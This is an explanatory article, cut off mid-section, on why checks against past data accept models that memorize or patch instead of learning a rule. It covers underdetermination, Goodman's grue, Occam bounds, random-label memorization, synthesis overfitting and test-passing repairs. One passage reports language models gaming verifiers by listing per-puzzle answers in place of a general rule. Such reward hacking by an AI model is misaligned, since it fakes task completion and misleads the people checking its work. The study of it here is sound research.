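# Checks against past data that accept memorized models

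## What does it mean to fit past data without explaining it?

In the broad sense used in science and computing, a model is anything that takes a case and returns an answer, such as an equation that gives a planet's position on a date, a program that works out a tax bill, or a neural network that labels a photograph. People usually test a model first on data they already have. They run it on recorded cases and accept it if its answers match the recorded ones. But a model can match every record without containing any of the rule that produced the records, because storing them is enough to reproduce them.

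### The check

The recorded data make up the *history*, D for short. Different fields fill it with different things (worked examples, observations, test cases, or transitions, which record a situation, an action and what came next), but each item comes down to a pair (x, y): an input and the answer that went with it. A *consistency check* is a test that a model passes if and only if it reproduces every item in the history. In symbols, a model f passes on D exactly when

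f(x) = y for every pair (x, y) in D.

*Searching Latent Program Spaces* (Macfarlane and Bonnet, 2024) uses this condition to define solving a task in program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from examples. *Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a system that learns unfamiliar video games. In *Twin*, x is a screen and the player's action, and y is the next screen. The system may not make a scored move until its own program for the game reproduces every transition so far.

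The condition covers only the pairs in D. For any other input, f can return anything or crash without changing the result of the check.

A consistency check is one kind of *verifier*, a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed model, program or answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, counts as verifiers programs that compare a final answer with an answer key, tests that run code to see what it does, and language models that act as judges.

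Machine learning measures the same kind of fit by degree. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) defines a predictor's training error as the fraction of recorded examples it gets wrong, and its true error as the probability that it gets a fresh example from the same source wrong. A model passes a consistency check only if its training error is zero. In the book's first illustration, a newcomer to an island wants to predict from colour and softness whether a papaya will be tasty, in a market where half of them are. A predictor that stores the verdict on every papaya the newcomer has tasted, and returns "not tasty" for all others, has a training error of zero but a true error of one half, no better than a coin toss.

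That is an extreme case of *overfitting*, which means fitting the accidents of the available data at the cost of accuracy on new data. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes the ordinary case, a model that matches its training data so closely that it fails on new data. Testers usually look for overfitting with *held-out data*, which they keep from the model's builders and use only for testing.

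### Three programs that pass

Suppose a machine doubles any number it receives. An observer who doesn't know this has recorded three cases: 1 gives 2, 3 gives 6, and 5 gives 10. Here are three programs the observer might write, with their answers on the recorded inputs and on one new input, 7.

| Program | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the input | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| A table with three rows: 1 gives 2, 3 gives 6, 5 gives 10 | 2 | 6 | 10 | no answer |
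| Add one, except that 3 gives 6 and 5 gives 10 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 8 |

All three pass. The three-row program is a *lookup table*, a model that stores each recorded case with its answer and has no rule for other cases. The add-one program has the wrong rule, and it passes because of two *special-cased patches*, exceptions that the observer added only to make it match particular recorded cases. If somebody had kept the pair "7 gives 14" as held-out data, both programs would have failed on it.

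They would have failed differently, though. The table returns nothing for 7, so anyone who uses it finds out at once that it has run out. The patched program returns 8, a perfectly ordinary number with no sign that anything is wrong. (A table with a default answer, like the papaya predictor, loses this advantage.)

A programmer can write either of the bad programs without meaning to cheat. Lyu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Programming*, point out that it is always possible to write code that works exactly for the given examples by chaining instructions of the form "if the input is this, return that". The patched program arises just as easily if the records arrive one at a time. After "1 gives 2", adding one is a reasonable guess. Then "3 gives 6" arrives, the check fails, and the smallest edit that restores a pass is an exception for 3. The same thing happens at 5. The program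 passes after every edit, and the check never requires a change to the original guess.

The same problem occurs in several fields. Program synthesis systems build programs from example inputs and outputs, and the programs may be correct only on those examples. Automated program repair tools edit faulty code until it passes a test suite, and they can do so in unwanted ways, such as deleting the lines that raise an error the tests forbid. An executable *world model* is a program that predicts how an environment changes after each action. Its builders often accept it after a *replay check*, which reruns past actions in the model and compares its predictions with the record. Developers train and test language models with automatic checkers, and a model can learn to produce whatever the checker accepts, whether or not it has done the task. Scientists choose among theories that fit the same observations,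 and some of those theories fit because scientists adjusted them after making the observations.

### A working sense of "explaining"

Of the three programs, only "double the input" seems to explain the three records. We can start by saying that a model explains a history if it is a compact rule that also holds on cases nobody used to build it.

Chaitin (2005), in *Epistemology as Information Theory*, traces the demand for compactness to Leibniz, who observed in 1686 that some equation passes through any finite set of points, even random ones, though the equation for random points will be extremely complex. The mathematician Hermann Weyl concluded in 1932 that if laws may be as complex as one likes, the concept of a law is empty, because some law will always fit the data. Chaitin treats a theory as a computer program that calculates the facts, and measures both in bits. Any finite set of facts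 has a program about as long as the facts themselves that just prints them out. Chaitin does not count such a program as a theory, and holds that a real theory succeeds to the extent that it is much shorter than the facts it calculates.

With only three records, the difference in length is trivial. With a thousand different inputs, including 1, "double the input" stays the same length, while the table grows to a thousand rows. The add-one program is almost as long as the table. Adding one and doubling agree only at 1, so the program needs an exception for each of the other 999 inputs, which makes it essentially a lookup table too.

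A short rule can fit the past data and still fail on new cases, so the definition requires a rule to hold on new cases as well as be compact. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) names its game-playing system after Tycho Brahe, the astronomer who charted the sky with unmatched precision but died before Johannes Kepler found the laws of planetary motion in his data. Brahe's catalogue reproduces his observations perfectly, but it gives no positions for nights when he did not observe, while Kepler's laws do. The catalogue would still score higher than the laws on an exact check, because every measurement contains some error and any smooth law will miss the recorded figures slightly. Exact checks are therefore much better suited to computer programs and games, where the same input always gives the same output, than to telescope observations.

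Philosophers disagree about whether a rule explains anything just by being compact and predicting well. The last research question here is whether this working sense of explanation is enough.

### Three ways to pass and be wrong

Models that pass a consistency check and then fail do so for different reasons, and it helps to keep the reasons apart.

One is pure memorizing, as in the three-row table. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found language models doing this on a set of logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and states which trains go east. The task is to find a general rule, such as that a train goes east if it has a red car. Some models instead returned a list: train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on. A checker accepts this list if it tests only whether the answer labels the puzzle's trains correctly.

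Another way to fit past data without explaining it is to patch a wrong rule, as in the add-one program. Designers of systems that write world models plainly worry about this, judging by their prompts. The instructions in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) tell the model-writer to find one general rule when samples disagree and "not stack special cases for each one". Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested agents whose controller repeatedly prompts them to replace special cases with shared rules. Such prompts are not evidence of how often the problem occurs.

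A *memorizing model* matches the history through stored cases or patches and does poorly on new cases. The remaining failure is a sound rule with a part missing. None of the three programs shows this failure, but a small change to the machine would produce it. If the machine doubled inputs up to 50 and returned 100 for anything larger, "double the input" would still pass on the three records. The rule would be compact, store nothing, and be right about 7, but at 60 it would return 120 instead of 100.

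Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, built such a case from a board game with an extra tiebreak rule. The rule decides 2.5% of games played with random moves and about half of those played by a competent planning program. If the tiebreak decided no game in the random sample, a model without the rule could reproduce every sampled transition. A planner that relied on this model lost 1.6 games for every one it won. The model failed because its data included no games decided by the tiebreak, so "overfitting" is the wrong word for the error.

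The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one failure can be useless against another, or even make it more likely. A limit on program length rules out tables and long lists of exceptions. But the program without the cap at 100 is shorter than the correct one, so a preference for short programs favors the mistake. Held-out cases quickly expose memorizing, but they won't reveal the missing cap if they all lie below 50.

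### Why people use these checks anyway

People accept models on this basis despite its well-known weakness, mostly because the check takes so little work to run. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi write that the reward used in training language models takes little computation, needs no human labels, and is widely assumed by developers to be hard to game, though they dispute that assumption. In the design that Aguilar Martín examines, the check also takes little computation, and it is the only test a world model must pass before it is used.

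Rodionov works on ARC-AGI-3, as do Skoutnev and colleagues. In this benchmark of small games without instructions, every action counts toward the score. Checking a world model against past data has the further advantage that rerunning old actions inside the model doesn't add to that count, as an experiment in the real game would.

The check is also exact, so its failures are informative. The routine in *Twin* compares the predicted screen with the recorded one cell by cell and returns the transitions and cells that differ, which Skoutnev and colleagues call "at once a consistency test and a free bug report". A case on which a model gives a wrong answer is a *counterexample*, and one is enough to show that the model is wrong, however many other cases it gets right. For example, plain "add one", without its patches, returns 4 for the input 3, where the record has 6. Lehmann and colleagues see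 a related benefit in requiring an agent to write its idea of a game as a program that it can run against the record, because this turns a loose interpretation into a definite hypothesis that can fail.

A mismatch is evidence against the model only if the record and the comparison are sound. A checker that compares answers as strings may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi report that wrong reference answers affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises. Even so, a mismatch always gives the builder something specific to investigate.

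There is some evidence that the checks help. Rodionov compared four versions of one game-playing agent under four combinations of language model and reasoning effort, and the version with replay checking came first under all four, sometimes narrowly. It also used substantially more resources. Running the check takes few resources, but getting a model to pass it may take many more. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the check, because that version also had ready-made templates and a fixed interface that the others lacked.

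Skoutnev and colleagues write that their check certifies that a model is consistent with observed data, not that it is correct on unseen states, and Rodionov makes the same distinction. The more wrong models that would also pass a check, the weaker the evidence a pass provides, and with no limit on the programs allowed, infinitely many wrong ones fit any finite history.

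## Why can past data not separate a rule from a lookup table?

One line of algebra is enough to show that infinitely many wrong models fit any finite history. Take the doubling machine again, with its three records (1 gives 2, 3 gives 6, 5 gives 10), and consider the formula

2x + c(x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 5).

At each recorded input one of the brackets is zero, so the formula returns 2, 6 and 10 whatever c is. At 7 the brackets multiply to 48, and the formula returns 14 + 48c. Setting c to 0 gives the true rule. Setting it to −1/8 gives 8, the same wrong answer as the patched add-one program, and any other answer can be produced by choosing a suitable c. A fourth record, 7 gives 14, rules out every c except 0, but multiplying by a fourth bracket, (x − 7), lets c take any value again.

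### Underdetermination

Philosophers call it *underdetermination* when the available evidence is not enough to settle what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it is consistent with both one orange and eight apples and two oranges and six apples. The entry also quotes John Stuart Mill, who held that accounting for all the known facts does not make a hypothesis probably true. Two conflicting hypotheses sometimes account for them equally well, and there may be a thousand more that nobody has thought of.

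Philosophers disagree about how much follows from this. According to the entry, scientists rarely choose among curves through points, so the algebra proves little about physics or biology. Larry Laudan objected in 1990 that people infer from "logic alone permits many theories" that "many theories are equally reasonable", although scientists also have principles of good reasoning that rule out some theories. A follower of W. V. O. Quine can answer that those principles are also beliefs, which people could revise like any others.

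The dispute matters less for programs. A programmer needs only a minute to write a rival that fits the same data, so nobody has to argue that rivals exist. A consistency check also uses none of Laudan's further principles.

Even a failed check does not settle whether to reject a theory. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a prediction comes from a theory together with many background assumptions, so a wrong prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. When Newton's theory got the orbit of Uranus wrong, astronomers kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They tried the same with Mercury, proposing a planet they named Vulcan, but no such planet exists, and Mercury's orbit had no good explanation until Einstein's general relativity. Astronomers proposed both planets to save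 Newton's theory, and they could not tell from the existing observations of the orbits which proposal was right.

### Grue

Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" (1955) makes the problem worse by casting doubt on the difference between a rule and a patched rule. Every emerald examined so far is green, and people conclude that all emeralds are green. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, this inference rests on the idea that a generalization gains support from its instances.

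Goodman then coined the word "grue". *The Effects of Goodman's Nominalist Constructionalism on his Epistemology* (Shottenkirk, 2009) quotes the definition, under which "grue" applies to things examined before some time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. No emerald has to change colour. Suppose t is midnight tonight. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. So "all emeralds are grue" has as many instances in its favour as "all emeralds are green", yet it implies that emeralds first examined tomorrow will be blue.

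Whether a program looks like one clean rule or a rule with an exception depends partly on what the programming language has built in. In a language with "green" and "blue" built in, the "grue" rule is "if someone examined it before t, return green; otherwise return blue", which looks like a special case because it includes a date. But Goodman's argument also works in reverse. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before t if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, otherwise bleen", so for them "green" is the word with a date in it. Broadview Press' *Sceptical Doubts and Puzzles* (2011) leaves this definition as an exercise and concludes that what people count as illegitimate depends on where they start.

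Goodman concluded that nothing in the form of the two statements separates them. He held that "green" supports projection to new cases because it is better *entrenched*, meaning that people have often used it in predictions, both successful and unsuccessful, and have hardly ever used "grue". Where the two conflict, he preferred the entrenched word. Critics were unpersuaded, and *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that the theory fails to solve the problem. Entrenchment seems to be a better description of human habits than a reason to trust them, and it helps little with an unfamiliar game, where nobody has a habit of prediction.

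Frank Jackson argued in 1975 that there is no new riddle of induction. The examined emeralds are grue only because somebody examined them before the cutoff date. If nobody had, they would still have been green, and so not grue, and Jackson held that this dependence spoils the inference. His argument relies on knowing what the emeralds would have been like if nobody had examined them, which past data doesn't show.

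### The models that survive

Learning theory makes progress by asking which models the builder could have offered in the first place. Suppose the builder must choose from a fixed set H of candidate models, or *hypotheses*. The members of H that reproduce the whole history D make up the *version space*:

V(D) = {h in H : h(x) = y for every pair (x, y) in D}.

New records can only remove models from the set that fits the past data. A consistency check tests whether a model fits the data, so it cannot rank the models that do.

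In *SynGuar*, Wang, Baluta and colleagues (2021) estimated how many programs still fitted the examples given to a tool that learns text-editing programs. The task was to split a string into its first four words and put commas between them. Their upper estimates were about 10^42 programs in the tool's language after one example, about 10^20 after two, 304,128 after four, and 18 after twelve. The fifth, ninth and tenth examples eliminated no programs. Given only two examples, the tool returned a program that copied the first two characters of the string instead of its first word, because in both examples the first separator happened to come after two characters.

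Now suppose H contains every possible table for yes-or-no questions about strings of 20 bits. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, such strings, and a complete table assigns yes or no to each, so there are 2^1,048,576 tables. For any string not in the history, each table that fits the history and has "yes" for that string can be paired with a table that has "no" there and is identical everywhere else. The second table also fits the history, so exactly half the tables that fit have "yes" for that string, however many records the history contains. If the builder may choose any table, past data give no reason to prefer one answer over the other on a new case.

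### How many records are enough

With a smaller class the survivors can be trustworthy as a group. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*, are the source of the standard result. Suppose the m recorded inputs are independent random draws from some source, and H is finite. If

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

where |H| is the number of hypotheses in H, then with probability at least 1 − δ every hypothesis that fits all m records is wrong on at most a fraction ε of fresh draws from the same source.

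The proof in *Consistent Learners, Occam's Razor* (Kanade, 2017) is short. A hypothesis counts as bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of draws.

1. A bad hypothesis is right about one random record with probability below 1 − ε. It is right about m independent records with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that even one of them fits all m records is at most |H|e^(−εm).
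3. Setting this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the bound.

Here are the numbers for the 20-bit questions, with ε and δ both at 0.05.

| What the builder may choose from | Natural log of the number of choices | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2^20 rules (about a million) | 13.9 | 338 |
| All programs of 1,000 bits | 693 | 13,923 |
| All tables | 726,817 | about 14.5 million |

A thousand bits is about 125 characters of program text, so the middle row is a reasonable case. The figure for tables is useless because only 1,048,576 inputs exist. If every input is equally likely, a sample of 14.5 million draws would miss about one of them on average, so the theorem isn't needed when the sample already covers almost every input.

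Each doubling of the hypothesis class adds about 14 to the number of records required. Passing the check is therefore strong evidence when the builder could choose from only a few hypotheses, but weak evidence when the builder could write any program, even if the model and the records are identical.

The guarantee fails for a lookup table when the builder fills it in after seeing the records, because that amounts to choosing from all tables. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that the guarantee would hold unchanged for a small class made up entirely of complicated models. Suppose someone filled in a million complete tables at random before collecting any data. With 338 random records, the probability that any table with an error above 5% passes is at most 5%, just as for a million simple rules.

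A table that stores only the rows it needs still has too few records to satisfy the bound. According to Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, storing one labelled case takes n + 1 bits when inputs have n bits, which makes 21 bits here. A table with m rows is then one of 2^(21m) possibilities, and the bound requires about 291m + 60 records for a class of that size. The history has only m records, and each new one raises the requirement by 291. For programs in general, the bound at 5% error requires about 14 records per bit of program, which is one reason to penalize complexity.

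Wang and colleagues apply the bound after some examples have already ruled out programs. When twelve examples had left 18 programs, they treated those 18 as the class and calculated that 137 more examples would suffice, for a total of 149. Across two sets of text-editing tasks, their tools needed averages of about 197 and 357 examples for an error of at most 5% with 98% confidence. Existing tools may return a program after two to four examples.

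A larger class can slow a search even when it leads to the same answer. In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) gave one tool increasingly expressive languages for describing a condition that holds throughout a program's loop. Whenever the tool proposed a wrong condition, a checker returned a counterexample. On one problem, the tool needed 57 rounds with a language of linear expressions and 88 with full integer arithmetic, and ended with the same condition both times. It spent the extra rounds on wrong candidates that the richer language allowed. The bound does not cover these counterexamples, because the checker picked them rather than drawing them at random, but Padhi and colleagues proved a related limit. For any number m, with a rich enough language, every learner of this kind faces some problem that it cannot solve from m examples.

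Builders often accept large classes of rules because they are easier to search. In Kanade's example, each rule joins three "and" clauses with "or", over n yes-or-no features. Finding such a rule that fits the data is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A fast method exists for a broader class of formulas, but the number of records it needs grows with n³ instead of n.

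For infinite classes, learning theorists replace ln|H| with a measure of the class's flexibility. For yes-or-no questions, this measure is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that members of the class can label in every possible way. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that a guarantee covering every source of data exists if and only if the VC dimension is finite. Counting adjustable parameters is a poor substitute for the VC dimension, since the curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but an infinite VC dimension.

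### What the bound assumes

The proof multiplies probabilities, so it needs independent records. Consecutive moves in a game are not independent, because each one starts where the last ended. The proof also needs correct recorded answers and a class that nobody adjusted after looking at the data. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* notes that readers could easily take such results as a justification of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, and that the results belong to a restricted setting of noiseless, independent samples.

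The bound assumes that later cases come from the same source as the recorded ones, and this is the assumption whose failure is easiest to miss. A model of Aguilar Martín's board game that lacks the tiebreak can satisfy the bound and still lose to a competent opponent, because the bound covers only random play.

Goodman's riddle remains unsolved for the same reason. If H contains both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", both hypotheses pass on any number of emeralds drawn before midnight. The guarantee correctly covers both, since they agree on every draw from the source that produced the record. The dispute is over whether tomorrow's emeralds come from that source. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the assumption that they do a substantial one about the "uniformity of nature".

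### Networks that fitted random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained large neural networks to sort the small pictures in the CIFAR10 dataset into ten classes. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same settings. The new labels had no relation to the pictures, so a network could fit them only by memorizing.

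Zhang and colleagues trained a network with about 1.6 million adjustable parameters on CIFAR10 pictures, once with the true labels and once with random ones. It reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures both times. On held-out pictures it scored 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random labels, where guessing gives 10%. Training on random labels took only slightly longer. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can give any labels to any n inputs of d numbers each. For all 60,000 CIFAR10 pictures, that comes to 123,072 parameters, far fewer than the 1.6 million in their network.

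So the network's class included a model that memorized the whole training set, and the bound is too loose to be useful. At 32 bits per parameter and 5% error, it would require about 730 million pictures. Yet the network trained on true labels did well on new pictures. Zhang and colleagues tested the usual explanation, that this is due to explicit measures against overfitting, and found that they helped somewhat but were neither necessary nor sufficient. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues described another puzzling pattern, now known as *double descent*. As a class grows, error on new data falls, rises around the point where the class is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then often falls again.

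Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the size of the hypothesis class matters less than which hypotheses training favours. A small change to the bound accounts for this. Each hypothesis h gets a weight P(h) before any data is seen, and the weights add up to at most 1. The term ln(1/P(h)) then replaces ln|H|, so a heavily weighted hypothesis needs few records even in an enormous class. Equal weights of 1/|H| give the original bound.

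Wilson shows the effect with the curves that opened this section. A polynomial of order 150 can fit almost anything. If the fitting procedure penalizes higher powers more heavily, the polynomial becomes a straight line when the data lie on one, but it can still fit pure noise. Wilson argues that large networks behave in much the same way: they can store random labels, but they tend towards solutions that compress well. A common way to weight models favours those with a small compressed file size. Using such weights, Lotfi and colleagues proved in 2022 that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR10, with 95% confidence. The method also distinguishes learning from memorizing. On a collection of handwritten digits, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a meaningful bound for networks trained on the real data and an uninformative one for networks trained on noise.

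Sterkenburg and colleagues accept the bounds but think a gap remains, because the bounds are tight only if models that fit the data are also compressible under the chosen weights. That is an assumption about the data, which the theorem does not prove. Real pictures seem to satisfy it, which made the 16.6% figure possible, but it is not known why they do. Compressed length also depends on the description language. Weights that favour short programs will favour whichever of "green" and "grue" has its own word in the language, and the theorem holds either way.

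## How do program synthesis and program repair overfit their examples?

In *programming by example*, a user gives a tool a few inputs and the output each should produce, and the tool writes a program that turns those inputs into those outputs. According to Lyu and colleagues, the best-known product of this kind is FlashFill, which writes small text-editing programs for spreadsheets. Someone with a column of full names might type the initials for the first two rows and let the tool fill in the rest.

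A program synthesis tool searches a small programming language for a program that passes a consistency check on the user's examples. Usually many programs pass, and which one the user gets depends on how the tool orders its search or ranks its results. Automated program repair works similarly, but the tool starts from a faulty program and uses a test suite instead of examples.

### Proposing programs and refuting them

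Many synthesis tools collect their examples one at a time. In *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, or CEGIS, a learner proposes programs and a verifier looks for mistakes in them:

1. The learner proposes a program that fits every example so far. At the start there are no examples, so any program will do.
2. The verifier tries to prove that the program is correct. If it succeeds, the loop ends.
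3. If the program is wrong, the verifier returns a counterexample together with a correct output for it.
4. The learner adds this pair to the examples and goes back to step 1.

Suppose the task is to return the larger of two numbers, a and b. A full specification is that the answer must be at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. This covers every pair of numbers without giving a method for finding the answer. A run might go like this:

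| Round | Program proposed | Verifier's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a | Wrong for (0, 1), where the answer is 1 |
| 2 | Return b | Wrong for (1, 0), where the answer is 1 |
| 3 | Return 1 | Wrong for (0, 0), where the answer is 0 |
| 4 | Return a + b | Wrong for (1, 1), where the answer is 1 |
| 5 | Return a if a ≥ b, otherwise b | Correct for every pair |

Each of the four wrong programs fitted all the examples the learner had when it proposed that program. If the verifier had only three stored cases, (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), instead of a specification, it would accept "return a + b" in round 4 and the loop would end there. It would also accept a lookup table with three rows.

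With a full specification, no such table can pass, because there is always a pair of numbers it doesn't list. Overfitting still happens along the way, but it adds extra rounds and doesn't produce a wrong final program. With stored cases alone, the first program that fits them is the final one. Most programmers have only stored cases, since, as Lyu and colleagues point out, engineers are reluctant to write formal specifications and large software systems usually lack them.

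### What richer languages cost

For the first situation, Padhi and colleagues defined a way to measure overfitting by counting programs. Let S be a synthesis problem, which consists of a specification and a language E of allowed programs, and let Z be a set of correct examples. The *potential for overfitting*, Ω(S, Z), is the number of programs in E that fit every example in Z but violate the specification, which is the size of the version space after removing the correct programs. If Ω is zero, every program in E that fits the examples is correct. If it is above zero, the learner may pick a wrong program and cannot detect the error from the examples.

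Adding programs to the language can never lower Ω, because every wrong program that fitted the examples is still in the language. Padhi and colleagues also proved that a large enough language makes overfitting unavoidable for some problems. For example, if there are ten possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, there are 45 ways to choose two inputs and four ways to answer them, which makes 180 different sets of two examples. If every function in the language had some set of two examples that only it fitted, the language could contain at most 180 functions. There are 1,024 possible functions, and any language with more than 180 of them must contain at least one that no two examples can distinguish from all the others.

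Their matching theorem for infinitely many inputs requires a language that can express more functions than there are whole numbers, which is impossible for any language of finite programs written in a finite alphabet. Overfitting is still possible in such a language, since the formula with the adjustable constant c gave infinitely many rivals to "double the input".

Padhi and colleagues tested five leading tools on 180 problems in which a tool must find a condition that holds throughout a program's loop. They ran each tool with six languages, from simple equalities up to full integer arithmetic, and a limit of 30 minutes per problem. Every tool failed on some problems that it could solve with a simpler language. CVC4 failed on 21 such problems once it was allowed to multiply by constants.

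A larger language also takes longer to search, so not all of this is overfitting. In one tool that Padhi and colleagues examined closely, 67% of the slowdowns came with no change in the number of rounds, and only 27% came with more rounds, the sign of overfitting. The loop problem that took this tool 88 rounds and 68 seconds with full arithmetic took only 19 rounds and a third of a second with a language of simple inequalities. With full arithmetic, one condition the tool tried allowed for y = 1, y = 0 and m < 1 as separate alternatives, which looks very much like a set of special-case patches.

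The first remedy is to run several copies of a tool in parallel, each with a different language, and take the first answer. This reduced failures for all five tools, but the amount of computation grows with the number of copies. The second remedy, *hybrid enumeration*, covers all the languages in a single search, trying small programs in simple languages first and reusing them as parts of larger ones. On problems from a 2018 competition, the winning tool solved 115 in 2,191 seconds. With hybrid enumeration, the same basic tool solved 117 in 429 seconds, including two that no competitor had solved.

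These gains are in speed, since the verifier would have rejected the wrong programs anyway. Padhi and colleagues state that their definition does not apply to programming by example, where the examples are the whole specification. Every program that fits the examples counts as correct, even one that fills the user's spreadsheet with wrong initials, so Ω is always zero. To say that a program built from examples has overfitted, one needs a target beyond the examples, such as the program the user had in mind.

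### How many examples would be enough

Wang and colleagues work with such a target. In their word-splitting task, the tool still returned an overfitted program after nine examples, when up to 144 programs fitted those examples. Their method, SynGuar, has two phases.

In the first phase, SynGuar takes examples one at a time and keeps an upper estimate of how many programs fit all of them so far. The estimate is easy to compute because SynGuar stores these programs as a graph of interchangeable parts. It adds the counts where the graph offers alternatives and multiplies them where a program combines several parts. After each example, it uses the new count to determine whether narrowing the set further is worthwhile.

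In the second phase, SynGuar uses the Occam bound to calculate from the number of remaining programs how many fresh random examples to request. For the 18 programs left after twelve word-splitting examples, an allowed error of 5% and an allowed failure probability of 2% give 20 × (ln 18 + ln 50), or just over 136, which rounds up to the 137 extra examples. These must be fresh because the first twelve helped to choose the 18 programs. If SynGuar had moved to the second phase after a single example, it would have needed 2,018 more.

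The extra examples made a large difference. SynGuar found the right program in all 32 runs for 14 of 16 text-editing tasks, while the same tool with four random examples did so for none. Requiring all 32 runs to succeed somewhat exaggerates SynGuar's advantage. Across individual runs, the tool found the right program 34% of the time with four examples and 94% of the time with SynGuar's larger samples. On a second set of 59 tasks, another tool solved 53 with SynGuar and 36 with the examples supplied with the tasks.

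The second tool also needed more examples when its programs could contain exceptions. It could write programs with no conditions, one "if", or two. For tasks that needed no condition, choosing a program with one raised the number of examples required by 1,166 on average. One task needed 213 examples for a program without conditions, about 1,300 with one and about 2,400 with two. Special-cased patches are conditions of this kind, so a language that permits them needs far more data before a pass is good evidence that a program is correct.

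Spreadsheet users are unlikely to type 149 examples to split some words, so SynGuar makes more sense when a machine can supply the answers, such as when reconstructing an existing program that the tool can run. The guarantee also applies only to inputs from the same source as the examples, which in these experiments was a generator of random strings. A program could be right on almost all of those strings but do badly on real names and addresses, which look different.

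### Repairs that delete the problem

Repair tools check their fixes against a test suite, a small set of past examples that developers wrote for another purpose. GenProg, an influential early tool for C programs, takes a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. It finds the statements that run during the failing tests, then makes variants by deleting code or copying in code from elsewhere in the same program. It scores the variants by the tests they pass, recombines the better ones, and continues until a variant passes every test. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs.

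Researchers call a patch *plausible* if it passes the whole test suite, and *correct* if the program then does what its developers intended. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked which patches from GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE, were plausible and which were correct. Most of the plausible patches were equivalent to a single deletion, or to a single added instruction to leave the function or the program early. So Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove behaviour, by deleting code, forcing a condition to be always true or always false, or making a function return early.

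| Tool | Bugs attempted | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | 105 | 27 | 3 | All, by design |

A tool that can only remove behaviour therefore did at least as well as the other three, which is strong evidence that passing the test suites did not show that a program had been repaired. According to Qi and colleagues, this usually happens because one test exposes a fault in a feature that no other test uses, so removing the feature makes the test pass.

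One bug was in libtiff, a library for reading image files, where a faulty check for integer overflow rejected valid input. The tests included that valid input but no input that the check should reject. The generated patches removed the check, which brought back a security hole from an earlier version. A remote attacker could use the hole to run their own code.

The fall from 55 fixed bugs to 18 came from test scripts that didn't properly check the patches, rather than from overfitting. Of the 414 patches reported for GenProg, 304 gave wrong results on tests that the tool already had. Many test scripts checked only whether the program had ended with an exit code of zero, the usual signal for success, and ignored its output. For PHP, the patched interpreter also ran the script that judged it, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a success.

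GenProg still failed to produce correct patches when it was given better tests. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran the tool again. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. One likely reason is that GenProg couldn't express most of the correct patches, and a stronger check can only remove wrong candidates, not add correct ones. A later tool, SPR, could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could express only three of those.

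Enlarging the set of possible edits causes the same problem that Padhi and colleagues found with richer languages. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes Long and Rinard's study of SPR and its successor Prophet, in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When the tools accepted an early patch that passed, a larger search space led to fewer correct repairs. Accepting a wrong patch ends the search, whereas a wrong candidate in CEGIS with a full specification only leads to another round.

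### Judging repairs by tests the tool never saw

The bugs in the GenProg collection come from large programs with uneven tests, which could explain the results. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, used small programs with two independent test suites each. The programs were 998 faulty student submissions for six exercises in an introductory course. The instructor wrote one test suite from the assignment. Most of the other came from a tool that generates tests to cover every branch of a correct solution. A repair tool worked with the first suite, and the second served as held-out data.

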